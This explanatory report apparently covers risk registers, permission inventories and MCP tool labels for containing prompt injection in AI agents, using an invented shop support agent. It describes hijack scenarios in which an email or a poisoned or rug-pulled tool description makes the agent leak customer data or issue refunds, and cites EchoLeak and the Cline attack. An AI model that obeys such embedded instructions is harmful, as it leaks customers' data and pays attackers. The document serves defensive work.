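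The score sheet also counts existing controls when it scores a risk. The risk that untrusted text enters the agent's instructions gets a likelihood of 1 because the researcher already uses markers. That puts it below the threshold, so the register no longer requires any controls for it, including the markers. The sheet gives the markers as the reason for the low likelihood, but a developer could later remove them without breaking a listed requirement, and someone would have to notice and score the risk again. A team can avoid this by scoring each risk once without controls and again with them. The second score is the residual risk, which Khoo and colleagues want organisations to evaluate.

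### The support agent's lines

The shop first matches the agent's tools to capabilities. Refunds are business transactions, and looking up orders is file and data management. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* lists sending emails autonomously under official communication. The agent also writes in natural language, chooses tools and plans its steps, so it has six capabilities. These carry 17 risks, in addition to the 18 common ones, for a total of 35.

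Reading mail is harder to place, because ARC lists no capability for receiving messages from strangers. The closest entry is injection through malicious files or data. The older list cited EchoLeak, which began with an email, as a source for that entry, so GovTech evidently meant it to cover attacks that arrive by email.

The six lines below matter most for the support agent. The register lists only the element for each line, so the failure modes and hazards come from applying the paper's definitions.

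| Register line | What it means for the support agent | Element | Failure mode | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 044, injection through files or data | An outsider's email steers the agent | File and data management | External manipulation | All |
| 043, exposure of sensitive data | A reply contains another customer's order history | File and data management | External manipulation | Data |
| 032, unauthorised transactions | The agent refunds money that nobody is owed | Business transactions | External manipulation | Illegal activity |
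| 031, inaccurate promises | The agent promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer | Official communication | Agent failure | Misrepresentation |
| 015, overly permissive roles | The agent can look up every customer's orders | Roles and access controls | Inadequate resource | Identity and access |
| 017, delayed failure detection | The log shows only permitted calls, so nobody notices | Monitoring | Inadequate resource | Data |

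The shop needs to reword some lines before using them. Line 032 covers transactions outside the agent's approval thresholds, roles or authorisation limits, but a hijacked agent can refund an attacker $200 without exceeding its limit. The shop should instead define the risk as paying someone who isn't owed the money.

The two entries under official communication cover false promises and hiding that an AI wrote the message, but not leaks. The older list had separate entries for sending recipients malicious content and sending them sensitive data. The December register has neither under official communication, so the shop has to look for the leak risk under file and data management.

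The controls need checking too, because several appear one line away from the risk they address. For injection through files or data, the paper lists preferring search results from reputable websites and logging the system's health, neither of which would stop a hostile email. A more relevant control, banning outside files until someone has scanned them for threats, appears under the previous line.

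LatticeFlow AI's copy has the same fault, and lists confirmation of business transactions under inaccurate promises. This control requires the user to confirm each transaction, but the support agent's user is whoever sent the email, and an attacker who sent it would confirm. For this case, the register has a better control: the agent may only propose a transaction, and a separate controller executes it. If the controller checks the order and the amount, it works as an approval gate with a fixed rule.

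A Level 0 control requires a person to confirm high-impact or irreversible tool actions. GovTech counts payments and messages to outsiders among these. The control would have stopped the hijack, but ARC lists it under the risk that an agent picks the wrong tool, not under any of the injection risks. If the shop scored the tool-selection risk below its threshold, the approval requirement would no longer apply.

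### Injection and its consequences on separate lines

ARC links prompt injection separately to web search, computer use, and file and data management, and lists what a hijacked agent could then do on other lines of the register. Khoo and colleagues mention risks from two or more capabilities interacting only as a kind of residual risk, to look for after choosing controls, but that interaction is the main risk for the support agent.

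The capability list also leaves out who can write the data an agent reads. If the support agent handled only employees' mail, it would have the same six capabilities and the same 35 risks. Splitting the agent into one session that reads mail and another that makes payments wouldn't change the list either, because GovTech defines capabilities for the whole system.

The scores therefore have to carry the difference. In the invented scores below, the first number is impact and the second is likelihood.

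| Line | Scored separately | Scored as part of a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Injection through email | 2, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Exposure of customer data | 4, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Fraudulent refund | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |

On its own, an injected email is easy to send but only spoils an answer. Leaking an order history would be serious, but the agent would rarely do it by mistake. A wrong refund costs at most $200. In a hijack, the email causes both the leak and the refund, so both become more likely, and the register's injection entry takes on the impact of the leak. The total loss can also exceed $200 if the agent issues repeated refunds.

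| Minimum impact and likelihood | Lines kept if scored separately | Lines kept if scored as a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | All three | All three |
| 3 and 3 (the coder's company) | None | All three |
| 3 and 4 (the researcher's company) | None | All three |
| 4 and 4 | None | Injection and data exposure |

A reviewer who scored each line separately would require no controls for any part of the hijack at either example company's threshold. Cline's invented register failed in the same way. Lowering both minimums to 2 would bring those lines back, but probably many trivial ones too. Setting both to 4 would drop the refunds, which is reasonable only if the shop has capped their daily total.

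A reviewer can account for the combination in the impact score by scoring injection on its worst result. But the four factors for judging impact don't include the agent's other capabilities, so a reviewer could follow the instructions without considering those capabilities.

The impact scores can also fail to separate agents with very different access. According to its score sheet, the researcher example has no sensitive data and no privileged actions, yet injection still gets an impact of 4. The reason Khoo and colleagues give for that score would fit almost any agent. The support agent gets the same score, though it can read customers' personal data and pay out money. The shop could raise its own score to 5, but 5 means "catastrophic", which overstates the loss of one customer's order history.

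The likelihood score has a similar problem. The researcher's 5 is based on demonstrations that the attack works and requires no access, but it doesn't account for how often anyone tries it. The earlier estimate for the support agent ranged from 1% to 63% a year. If the shop copied a 5 from ARC into the likelihood column of a NIST register, a reader could think the attack was nearly certain. The shop should label the 5 as ease of attack and record the frequency estimate beside it.

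A better solution is to add a line for the combination itself: "An outsider's email makes the agent look up another customer's orders and send them to the outsider." This line would list two capabilities: file and data management, and official communication. Khoo and colleagues expect organisations to adapt the register. They also say a real case should support each risk, and EchoLeak is one for this line. Reviewers can use Meta's three properties to decide which agents need such a line.

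### Evidence that the method works

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC has had "no empirical evaluation yet". They don't compare its scores with later incidents or report whether two teams would score the same agent alike. The register's references show that its risks are real, but they don't show that the scores and thresholds select the right risks.

The closest thing to a trial of the framework comes from demonstrations of a tool for applying it. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web application in which language models read a description of an agent or its code, select its capabilities, and propose scores with reasons. The user has to review each step. One demonstration uses a customer service chatbot that makes transactions and can access sensitive customer data, much like the support agent. The tool produced more risks, and more serious ones, for this chatbot than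 for one that could only read files, but the paper gives no numbers.

A small pilot also tested the tool with GovTech's own governance and engineering staff. Participants rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5, and all said it more than halved the time an assessment took. Both findings are opinions from colleagues of the people who built the tool, and there was no independent list of risks to check the results against.

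One participant reported that the tool had missed a capability. Such an omission can be serious because the register then leaves out every risk attached to that capability. If the tool overlooked business transactions, the shop's draft register would have no line for refunds.

### Other sources of register lines

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. *Agent Risk Taxonomy*, from the security vendor Enkrypt AI, refers to the Top 10's entries by the codes ASI01 to ASI10. Shared codes help the shop compare its register with a supplier's, but ten headings can't replace scenarios written for a particular agent, so the shop could add the codes as a column and keep its own descriptions.

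Khoo and colleagues compare ARC with an earlier OWASP guide to agent threats. They say the guide covers attacks on tools, memory and groups of agents well but has less on governance. They also consider this kind of threat modelling too complex for developers without security training. They are judging an alternative to their own framework, but the two do differ in purpose, since the OWASP guide is for security engineers and ARC is for governance teams.

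Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also publishes a broader guide, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It first appeared in January 2026 and was updated to version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers accountability, testing and user training as well as risk assessment. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, the IMDA framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

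The guide isn't a risk register, so someone has to extract the entries from it. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* divides version 1.5 into 18 risks and 94 controls, but this is one vendor's interpretation.

IMDA's framework is more useful to the shop for describing and scoring the agent. It separates the actions an agent can take from its autonomy, or how freely it decides what to do. It also separates reading from writing, while ARC combines them in its file and data management capability. Under ARC, an agent that can only look up orders still gets a line for deleting them, which the reviewer has to remove by giving it a low score.

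IMDA also considers whether an action is reversible, which ARC's impact factors don't include. By that test, the leak should get a higher impact score than the refund, since the shop may recover the money but not the data.

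## AgentRiskBOM: what a permission inventory should record

An ARC register covers only the capabilities that developers declare. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a fuller declaration, in a structured file that records what one deployed agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and what evidence of its actions would remain.

"BOM" stands for bill of materials, a manufacturer's parts list. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. Similar lists exist for AI models and their training data. An SBOM for the support agent might show that it contains a library for sending email, but not whether the agent can send email without approval. An AgentRiskBOM record links to the existing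 lists for components and model history, and adds what the agent is authorized to do.

### The ten field groups

The table lists what each group contains and the decision it supports for a reviewer worried about prompt injection. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes whenever the text does.

| Field group | Contents | What a reviewer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business | Whom to ask, and how much misuse would matter |
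| Model | Provider, model, version, where it runs, link to the model's own list | Whether a published hijack rate applies to this agent |
| Prompts and policy | Hashes of the instructions, control over changes, trusted inputs, injection defences | Whether outsiders' text reaches the model |
| Tools | Source, protocol, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | What a hijacked agent could do |
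| Memory and data | Document sources, data classification, retention, storage, retrieval logs | What could leak, and how long a planted instruction could survive |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, access to code, browser and network, isolation | Whether a hijack could spread beyond the listed tools |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approval gates, emergency stop | Which actions take effect before anyone sees them |
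| Links between agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust boundaries, how identity passes along | Whether another agent's permissions count as well |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and memory changes | Whether an investigator could reconstruct a hijack |
| Provenance | Author of the record, code version, time, signature, linked lists | Whether the record describes the agent now running |

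An owner may mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another record. The format records a hash of the agent's instructions instead of the text because, Dutta and Moharir argue, companies wouldn't adopt a format that made them disclose private prompts or credentials.

### The support agent's record

The entry below adds a few invented details to the support agent. It lists the credentials under tools, although Dutta and Moharir treat credential scope as a separate field.

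| Field group | Entry | What the owner probably doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner: head of customer support. Purpose: answer public email and refund small sums. Environment: live | How much work would stop if someone switched it off |
| Model | Supplier and product name | The exact version, if the supplier can change it under the same name |
| Prompts and policy | Hash of the shop's instructions. Trusted: those instructions. Untrusted: all email | Whether order records contain text that customers typed |
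| Tools | read_inbox, read_orders, send_reply, and issue_refund with a limit of $200 per refund | What else the order system's key can open, and which programs read the payment records |
| Memory and data | Customers' personal data. No memory between emails | How long the supplier keeps prompts, which contain that data |
| Orchestration | No code execution, no browser | Whether anything that displays a reply loads images, and whether the server blocks other network traffic |
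| Autonomy and authority | Sends all replies, and refunds up to $200, without approval | Whether the emergency stop also cancels refunds already in the queue |
| Links between agents | None | Whether a supplier's component passes email to another agent |
| Audit | Log of tool calls | Whether the log keeps the email that led to each call |
| Provenance | Written by hand, with a date | Whether anyone has changed the agent since |

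The owner could fill in the middle column from the product's settings and the shop's instructions. The right-hand column is harder to fill in. It records the kind of fact that mattered in both incidents, such as image loading in EchoLeak and the shared cache at Cline.

A reviewer also needs a rule for entries marked "unknown". *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 30 public agent repositories for engineering quality. For 12 of them, the models had not seen a file they needed, so the paper reported a range of possible levels and used the lower end as its main result. The shop could be similarly cautious by treating an unknown permission as one the agent has.

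Some of the unknowns don't fit neatly into any field. Dutta and Moharir describe no field specifically for what happens to the agent's output after it leaves, or for which programs use the data the agent changes. A reviewer could record both under "side effects", but only if they thought to check. The shop should add a field for each, and a third for tests of revoked credentials.

A permission inventory should also record the evidence behind each entry. Dutta and Moharir concede that their format depends on accurate declarations, so it captures declared permissions and can miss effective ones. AgentStripes grades evidence separately from the rating it supports, on a scale that runs from documentation to independent testing. It gives the example of an approval step that exists in the code but is switched off by a setting in production. An inventory could record that step as "approval gate: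 yes", but adding "according to the manual" would show the reviewer what to test.

### What the evaluation measured

Dutta and Moharir filled in records for 13 open-source agents that write code, answer questions from retrieved documents, or work in groups. One was Cline's coding assistant, not its triage agent. They then compared AgentRiskBOM with existing lists on 16 dimensions. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an SBOM scored 1.0, and two kinds of AI list scored 1.5 and 2.0.

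AgentRiskBOM's developers chose the 16 dimensions on which it is compared with three rivals. On 13 of them, AgentRiskBOM gets full marks and all three rivals get zero. Two of those 13, a comparison between versions and an audit-readiness score, are results that the developers' software calculates from a record. Some of the zeros also look harsh. CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM standard, has covered outside services, their providers and the classification of their data since 2020, so an SBOM could have earned partial credit for describing tools and their sources.

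The missing fields for approval gates and autonomy are a more serious gap, which standards bodies are addressing unevenly. Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, announced for autumn 2026, is designed to record which tools an agent may call and where it needs human approval. It also separates this declared behaviour from the agent's observed behaviour, which would help with AgentRiskBOM's main weakness. The G7 governments' minimum elements for AI systems, by contrast, have no separate element for autonomy. The working group considered one and decided against it, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

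The evaluation also used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as prompt injection and missing approval. A risk counted as visible if a record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice it. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM and 20.9% for an AI list. But the same two people designed the fields and decided which ones each risk required, so a perfect score was almost inevitable.

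### Detecting changes in permissions

AgentRiskBOM's software can compare two versions of a record, which would help detect what Dutta and Moharir call "authority drift". An agent may gain a new tool or lose an approval gate while its model and code stay the same, much as Hardy's compiler gained a permission.

To test the comparison, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each record, such as adding tools, widening permissions, removing approval gates or turning off logs. The software found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

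That result confirms that the software works, but it is only weak evidence of how often the software would catch a dangerous change in practice. Every change was to a field that the format already had, and the software had both versions to compare. Suppose a developer at the shop raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 in the payment service's code. If nobody updates the agent's record, the two versions of the record are identical and the software reports nothing. To catch this change, the shop would need to generate each new record from the live configuration, including the limits inside each tool.

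Dutta and Moharir also don't report false alarms. Correcting a spelling mistake changes a prompt's hash, so a check that stopped every release with a changed hash would soon annoy developers. The shop could instead require a review only when a change adds a write permission, removes a gate, widens a credential or exposes the agent to new outside text.

The audit results are more informative because the agents could score badly, and they did. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 for the evidence they would leave after an incident, and retrieval agents averaged 21.0. The score covers logging, log retention, tamper protection, control over prompt changes, hashes of tool descriptions, and the record's own provenance. Some of the low scores probably reflect decisions that an open-source project leaves to whoever runs the agent, such as how long to keep logs. But a company running the agent may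 not score better, since it may never have made those decisions.

Nobody gave the records to a security reviewer to see whether they led to better decisions, or tested whether a record made before a real incident would have revealed the risk. EchoLeak and the Cline attack would both be good test cases. A record of Cline's triage agent would have shown that it had shell access, took public issues as input and had no approval gate. That should have prompted a closer look, though the record might still have omitted the shared cache.

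### Seven risky agents and one High score

Dutta and Moharir also calculate a risk score out of 100 for each agent from six inputs: autonomy, the risk tier of the agent's most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, how long memory persists, and weak governance, such as missing logs or missing approval gates. The score places the agent in one of five categories, from Low to Critical.

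Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. Dutta and Moharir call this group the high-risk quadrant and suggest reviewing it first. But only AutoGPT, which scored 71.0, was labelled High, and no agent was labelled Critical or Low. The other 12 agents, including six in the quadrant, each got one of the two middle labels. A company that reviewed only agents labelled High or above would have missed six of the seven agents in the quadrant.

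A score that adds up several factors can hide a dangerous combination because a low value for one factor offsets a high value for another. The sketch below shows this with invented values from 0 to 10 and equal weights, though a real formula would be more complex. In the sketch, an archive agent searches and reorganises a company's internal files, and no outsider can write to anything it reads.

| Input | Support agent | Archive agent |
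|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 9 | 8 |
| Tool risk | 8 | 6 |
| Data sensitivity | 7 | 10 |
| Exposure to outsiders | 10 | 0 |
| Persistent memory | 0 | 10 |
| Weak governance | 4 | 8 |
| Average, scaled to 100 | 63 | 70 |

The archive agent gets the higher score, although a stranger can't send it an instruction. The support agent's score is lower partly because it has no memory, but the hijack described at the start needs only one email and no memory. If the shop improved its governance value to 0 by keeping better logs, the average would fall to 57, but the attacker would still get the customer's data and the $200. Multiplying the inputs instead of averaging them would be worse, because the zero for memory would make the support agent's score zero.

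A fixed rule avoids this problem because no other field can offset its conditions. The shop could write Meta's Rule of Two as a query on the record's fields that flags any agent with all three properties and no approval gate. Dutta and Moharir's software uses similar rules to recommend controls. For any agent that communicates externally, it recommends requiring approval before sending and keeping a list of permitted domains, whatever the agent's score. For the support agent, those recommendations are more useful than the label.

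Dutta and Moharir checked their score against a second formula with different weights. The two formulas ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), but gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%). Dutta and Moharir conclude that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels, and that the score is best used for sorting agents and noticing changes. The evidence for sorting is also weak, because with 13 agents, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Both formulas also used the same records, so any mistake in the records would affect both.

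AgentStripes combines fixed rules with a weighted score. It calculates the score from ratings of 40 capabilities, each from 0 to 3, but an agent with any serious safety capability rated below 2 can't rise above the second-lowest of eight levels, however high its score. One of these capabilities is keeping untrusted input separate from instructions, which an agent fails to do if, for example, it follows instructions in a support email to issue a refund. When Naik and colleagues varied the weights and similar settings at random 2,000 times, the final level never changed for more than one of the 30 repositories, whereas lowering the safety threshold from 2 to 1 changed the level of 13.

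A fixed rule still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the threshold. Naik and colleagues chose theirs, revised their rules after seeing early results, and haven't tested whether the levels predict harm. But a threshold is easier to debate than a weight. In their next version, for example, marking untrusted text as data will earn at most a 1, and a 2 will require approval or a pre-set list of permitted actions. Under that rule, the support agent would fail even with the markers that ARC requires of everyone, and the shop would know which control to add.

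### Three tiers and forbidden combinations

An organisation can also set rules for individual permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, sorts 15 permissions at a fictional software company into three tiers: deny by default (such as opening a pull request), grant with justification (such as exporting a file) and permit by default (such as reading a file the user uploaded).

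Each permission has to match a credential or limit that software can enforce. Noyan rejected "internal search" as a permission because no single credential covers it. This is a sensible test for any inventory entry because the owner then knows what to withdraw. However, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, found that few systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted.

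Noyan splits reading from writing where the security consequences differ and the company treats them as separate work. Reading mainly creates a risk of leaks, while writing lets an attacker persist in a system or impersonate someone. The support agent's tools fit this scheme except for issue_refund, because none of the 15 permissions allows moving money. The shop would have to add a permission for that, presumably in the first tier.

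The tiers apply to one permission at a time, so alone they would miss a dangerous combination of permissions. Noyan therefore adds fixed prohibitions, under which an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If an agent would otherwise have both permissions, the software removes the one that sends data out. For the support agent, this would stop the leak but also all replies to customers whose orders it had looked up. Noyan acknowledges that such bans can disrupt legitimate work if they don't distinguish between destinations. A limit on the addresses send_reply can use would make that distinction.

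Noyan's full design gives an agent a permission only if its department may have it, the current task needs it and no prohibition applies. A separate model judges what the task needs from the task's description. The support agent's task description is a stranger's email, so an attacker could write one that seemed to need every tool. Noyan says a manipulated model could grant anything up to the department's limit, except the forbidden combinations. He excludes fully autonomous service agents, such as the support agent, from his threat model, though he suggests giving each one its own limit.

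Noyan hasn't yet tested this design. He has published a dataset of 600 office tasks that a language model wrote and labelled with the permissions they need. One reviewer independently labelled 60 of the tasks and disagreed with the model about at least one permission in 20 of them. After a second look, the reviewer attributed half of these disagreements to their own mistakes. The reviewer and the model agreed much less on whether a task's data was of low, medium or high sensitivity, giving the same answer only 60% of the time. "Medium" was the least stable label, so Noyan dropped the ratings from his measurements.

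In the first version of the dataset, 46 tasks needed a permission that the department wasn't supposed to have. Most of the tasks were plausible, and Noyan reduced the number to three largely by widening the limits. For instance, three departments gained permission to read email because their staff routinely receive it from outside. An inventory based on job descriptions would also have set the limits too narrowly. However, the wider limits also let agents in those three departments read text from strangers.

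### The cost of a detailed record

AgentRiskBOM has 47 items in ten groups. Six of these items repeat for each tool, so the support agent's four tools bring its total to 65. Dutta and Moharir don't report how long a record takes to fill in or maintain, but they cite research showing that companies still struggle to produce and maintain SBOMs, which describe ordinary software and have far better tooling.

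An out-of-date record can be worse than a short one, because few people will check an entry that looks complete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners' time and fatigue affected how closely they monitored their agents. The people who maintain the inventory will probably have the same limits.

Software can fill in part of the record. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* describes an inventory that updates whenever an agent's model, tools, memory or data sources change. It lists each tool's name, description and address, but has no field for approval gates, autonomy or the scope of credentials. Automation therefore helps least with these fields, which matter most for prompt injection. It also copies the description supplied with each tool, even if it is unreliable.

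*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches a much shorter format. Its entry for an MCP server contains little more than a name, a version, a hash and a list of permissions, such as reading one folder and writing to another. The paper presents this as a concept, with no software to produce it. An entry like this would show that the support agent can issue refunds, but not that strangers write its input or that nobody approves the payments.

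For a shop with many agents, the best compromise is a short entry for every agent and a full record only for those that need it. The short entry should record the agent's owner and credentials, who can write to anything it reads, and what it can read, change, send and run, along with any approval gates. If the entry shows that the agent has all three of Meta's properties, or if any of the three is unknown, the agent gets the full record. The support agent would need the full record, but a tool that drafts slogans from the shop's own catalogue would not.

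A wrong short entry could let an agent skip the longer review, as could have happened with Copilot and Cline's triage agent. The short entry therefore needs evidence for any property it rules out, such as a test showing that the agent's output can't load an image or that no other program uses the files it changes. If the shop bought the agent, it may need to get that evidence from the supplier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recommends using contracts and procurement requirements to create the expectation that companies understand what their AI systems contain. The right-hand column of the support agent's record would make a good list of questions to put in the contract.

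## Model Context Protocol labels: whether tools describe their own powers reliably

If the support agent's four tools came from MCP servers, the shop could fill in part of its inventory automatically. Each server sends the agent's software the name, description and parameters of every tool it offers. The server can also attach labels, called annotations, that indicate whether a tool changes anything or reaches outside systems.

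The labels date from March 2025. The current revision of the standard, published on 28 July 2026, has the same four. The definitions below come from Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference for the standard's Python software.

| Label | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it | False |
| destructiveHint | It may make destructive changes | It only adds things | True |
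| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Repeating it may have an effect | False |
| openWorldHint | It may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | It works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | True |

destructiveHint and idempotentHint apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are cautious. A client (the software that runs the agent and connects it to servers) should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data and contact outsiders.

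Every label is only a hint, because nothing in the standard checks it against the tool's code. Clients should never decide how to use a tool based on labels from an untrusted server. According to a March post by the project behind the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked from the start how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the labels. The shop can therefore rely on labels it wrote for its own servers, but copying a stranger's labels into the inventory would only record unchecked claims.

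### Labels for the support agent's tools

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | True | Does not apply | Does not apply | True |
| read_orders | True | Does not apply | Does not apply | False |
| send_reply | False | Disputable | False | True |
| issue_refund | False | Disputable | False | True |

The disputable entries matter most for approval. Sending an email or issuing a refund adds something without deleting anything, and the project advises developers to set destructiveHint to false for additive operations. But the shop can't recall an email and may not be able to recover a refund. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) count any tool that can irreversibly send messages or move money as destructive. An honest developer could defend either value, and a client that uses the label would ask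 a person before paying out $200 only if destructiveHint is true.

openWorldHint is true for both read_inbox and send_reply, but for opposite reasons. The first lets strangers' text in, and the second lets data out. A reviewer who saw only the label couldn't tell which of Meta's three properties the tool gave the agent.

read_orders has the most reassuring labels of the four, since it is read-only and closed. It also returns customers' personal data, and a delivery note in an order could contain an injection. No label records how sensitive a tool's output is or who can write it.

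The labels also describe one tool at a time, while the hijack required read_inbox, read_orders and send_reply together. The project likewise notes that the risk of an email search tool depends on the agent's other tools. Users often combine tools from several servers, so no server's developer can label the combination. The client has the full list of tools and could flag any session that mixes closed-domain reading with open-world communication. This check would flag the support agent, but also an agent that read the shop's public catalogue and posted adverts.

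### Trusted and untrusted retrieval

A research system called Agent-Sentry uses a label that MCP lacks. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, divide tools into three classes:

- Trusted retrieval tools read data that the organisation's own system controls, such as a mail program's contacts and drafts.
- Untrusted retrieval tools read data that outsiders can influence, such as emails and attachments.
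- Action tools have effects outside the agent, such as sending or deleting email.

read_inbox is an untrusted retrieval tool, and send_reply and issue_refund are action tools. read_orders is in the trusted class only if customers can't type anything into an order record. A developer has to investigate that question before choosing a class, whereas "read-only" can be accurate without anyone asking it.

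The classes still depend on someone's judgement. Sequeira and Iqbal treat drafts as trusted because the mail program manages them, but a draft reply often quotes the email it answers. The classes also don't separate private from public data, so an inventory would need another field for sensitivity.

Agent-Sentry uses the classes to trace where the values in each tool call came from. It first compares the call with patterns from earlier legitimate runs. If the result is unclear, it allows calls with known values from trusted sources and passes the rest to a language model, which compares them with the user's request. On two sets of simulated attacks, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. Those figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the classes contributed.

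Like CaMeL and RATION, Agent-Sentry relies on a trusted user's request, so the support agent would be a hard case for it. The agent's legitimate replies also go to addresses taken from untrusted emails. The shop would benefit more from recording the classes in its inventory, where read_inbox would be marked as an entry point for attackers.

### How many tools have labels

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested 400 randomly chosen servers from the official registry, and 195 of them started. Of the 194 that offered tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Overall, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no labels, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. An inventory built automatically from these labels would therefore have many blanks, and a trial on well-known servers would make it look more complete than it is. Afsar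 tested only servers that run on the user's own machine, while about half the registry's servers are available only as hosted services.

The project's own example server labelled only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) labelled the rest. One of those tools, get-env, returns every environment variable, which is where programs often keep passwords and keys. It is correctly labelled read-only, non-destructive and closed-domain, but a reviewer relying on those labels would not learn that it can reveal secrets.

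Missing labels matter because most clients don't follow the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues studied 1,000 server repositories and 41 popular open-source clients and developer kits. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step on the server, and that another 20% have only the label. The split between these groups is uncertain (the first figure could be anywhere from 43% to 88%), but the combined estimate that 90% lack a confirmation step on the server is firmer.

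In 39 of the 41 clients, a destructive label did not affect whether the client asked a person to approve a tool call. Some asked regardless of the label, and the rest never asked. In all, 32 had no approval step in their default setup. An inventory that recorded "destructive: yes" for issue_refund would therefore not show that anyone approves refunds, and the shop would have to record the client's approval setting separately.

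Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every client asked a person for approval unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. Across all pairings of a sampled destructive tool with a client, the share with no enforced approval would fall from 74.9% to 5.4%, which is a strong argument for using the defaults. However, the share of pairings in which the client asks about a harmless tool would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

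### How often tools are mislabelled

The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose own labels mark them as safe. Adding tools that the initial search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Not all of these labels are wrong. Some may come from the dispute over whether sending a message is "additive", and human reviewers judged some of the actions the study called destructive to be reversible or harmless.

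Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, studied written descriptions instead of labels. They used language models to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code, and found a mismatch in 9.93%. The most common mismatches involved functionality, especially descriptions that listed features the tools didn't have, which is more often a nuisance than a danger. The study also covers undeclared side effects, such as a file search that uploads the user's query to a remote server. Such a tool could pass as read-only because it changes no files, even though it sends data out.

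These studies assess tools individually, so they don't show how often a server combines untrusted input with write or execute tools. Pynt, a security vendor, has studied the risk from combinations across 281 servers and advises customers to enable only the servers and tools they use. But a rate per server would miss agents like Cline's, which got untrusted input and a shell from different places. The shop would learn more by counting these combinations in its own agents.

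*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Who runs the server

The standard's warning applies to "untrusted servers", so the shop has to decide which servers it trusts. Ox Security's *Plug and Pray* report suggests that the information needed to decide is often missing. Between July and October 2026, Ox, a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, analysed 542,207 open-source components: npm packages, Python packages, MCP servers and agent skills (packaged instructions that extend an agent).

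Ox found an identifiable source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify what code is running. The magazine doesn't say whether these percentages cover every server Ox examined or only the suspicious ones, so the shop shouldn't treat them as rates for the whole registry.

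Several other figures concern only the components that Ox flagged:

- 22% of flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description.
- 16% of flagged MCP servers ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them.
- 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox observed.

The first figure shows why a tool's description belongs among the untrusted inputs in an inventory. The description goes into the model's context, so whoever writes it can try to instruct the agent without sending it an email. The figure doesn't mean that 22% of all MCP servers are poisoned.

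### Changes after approval

A server can also change a tool after someone has approved it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes this attack, known as a "rug pull". Suppose the shop reviews a supplier's refund tool and finds its description accurate. A month later, the server returns a longer description under the same tool name, with an added instruction for the agent to include recent order histories in every reply. The model reads the new text the next time the client loads the tool list.

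The standard includes a notice for changes to a tool list, but servers don't have to send it. In the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) said that servers offering these notices "should" send them, a weaker word than "must". Since July, clients receive the notices only if they subscribe, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Clients may also store a tool list for a period set by the server. This saves network traffic, but the client may load a different list when the period ends.

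The shop has two better controls. It can hash the tool's approved name, description, parameters and labels, and block the tool if the hash changes. If the server runs on the shop's own machines, it can also pin the software by fixing its version and turning off automatic updates. Straiker, another security vendor, recommends pinning local servers and permitting only specific tools.

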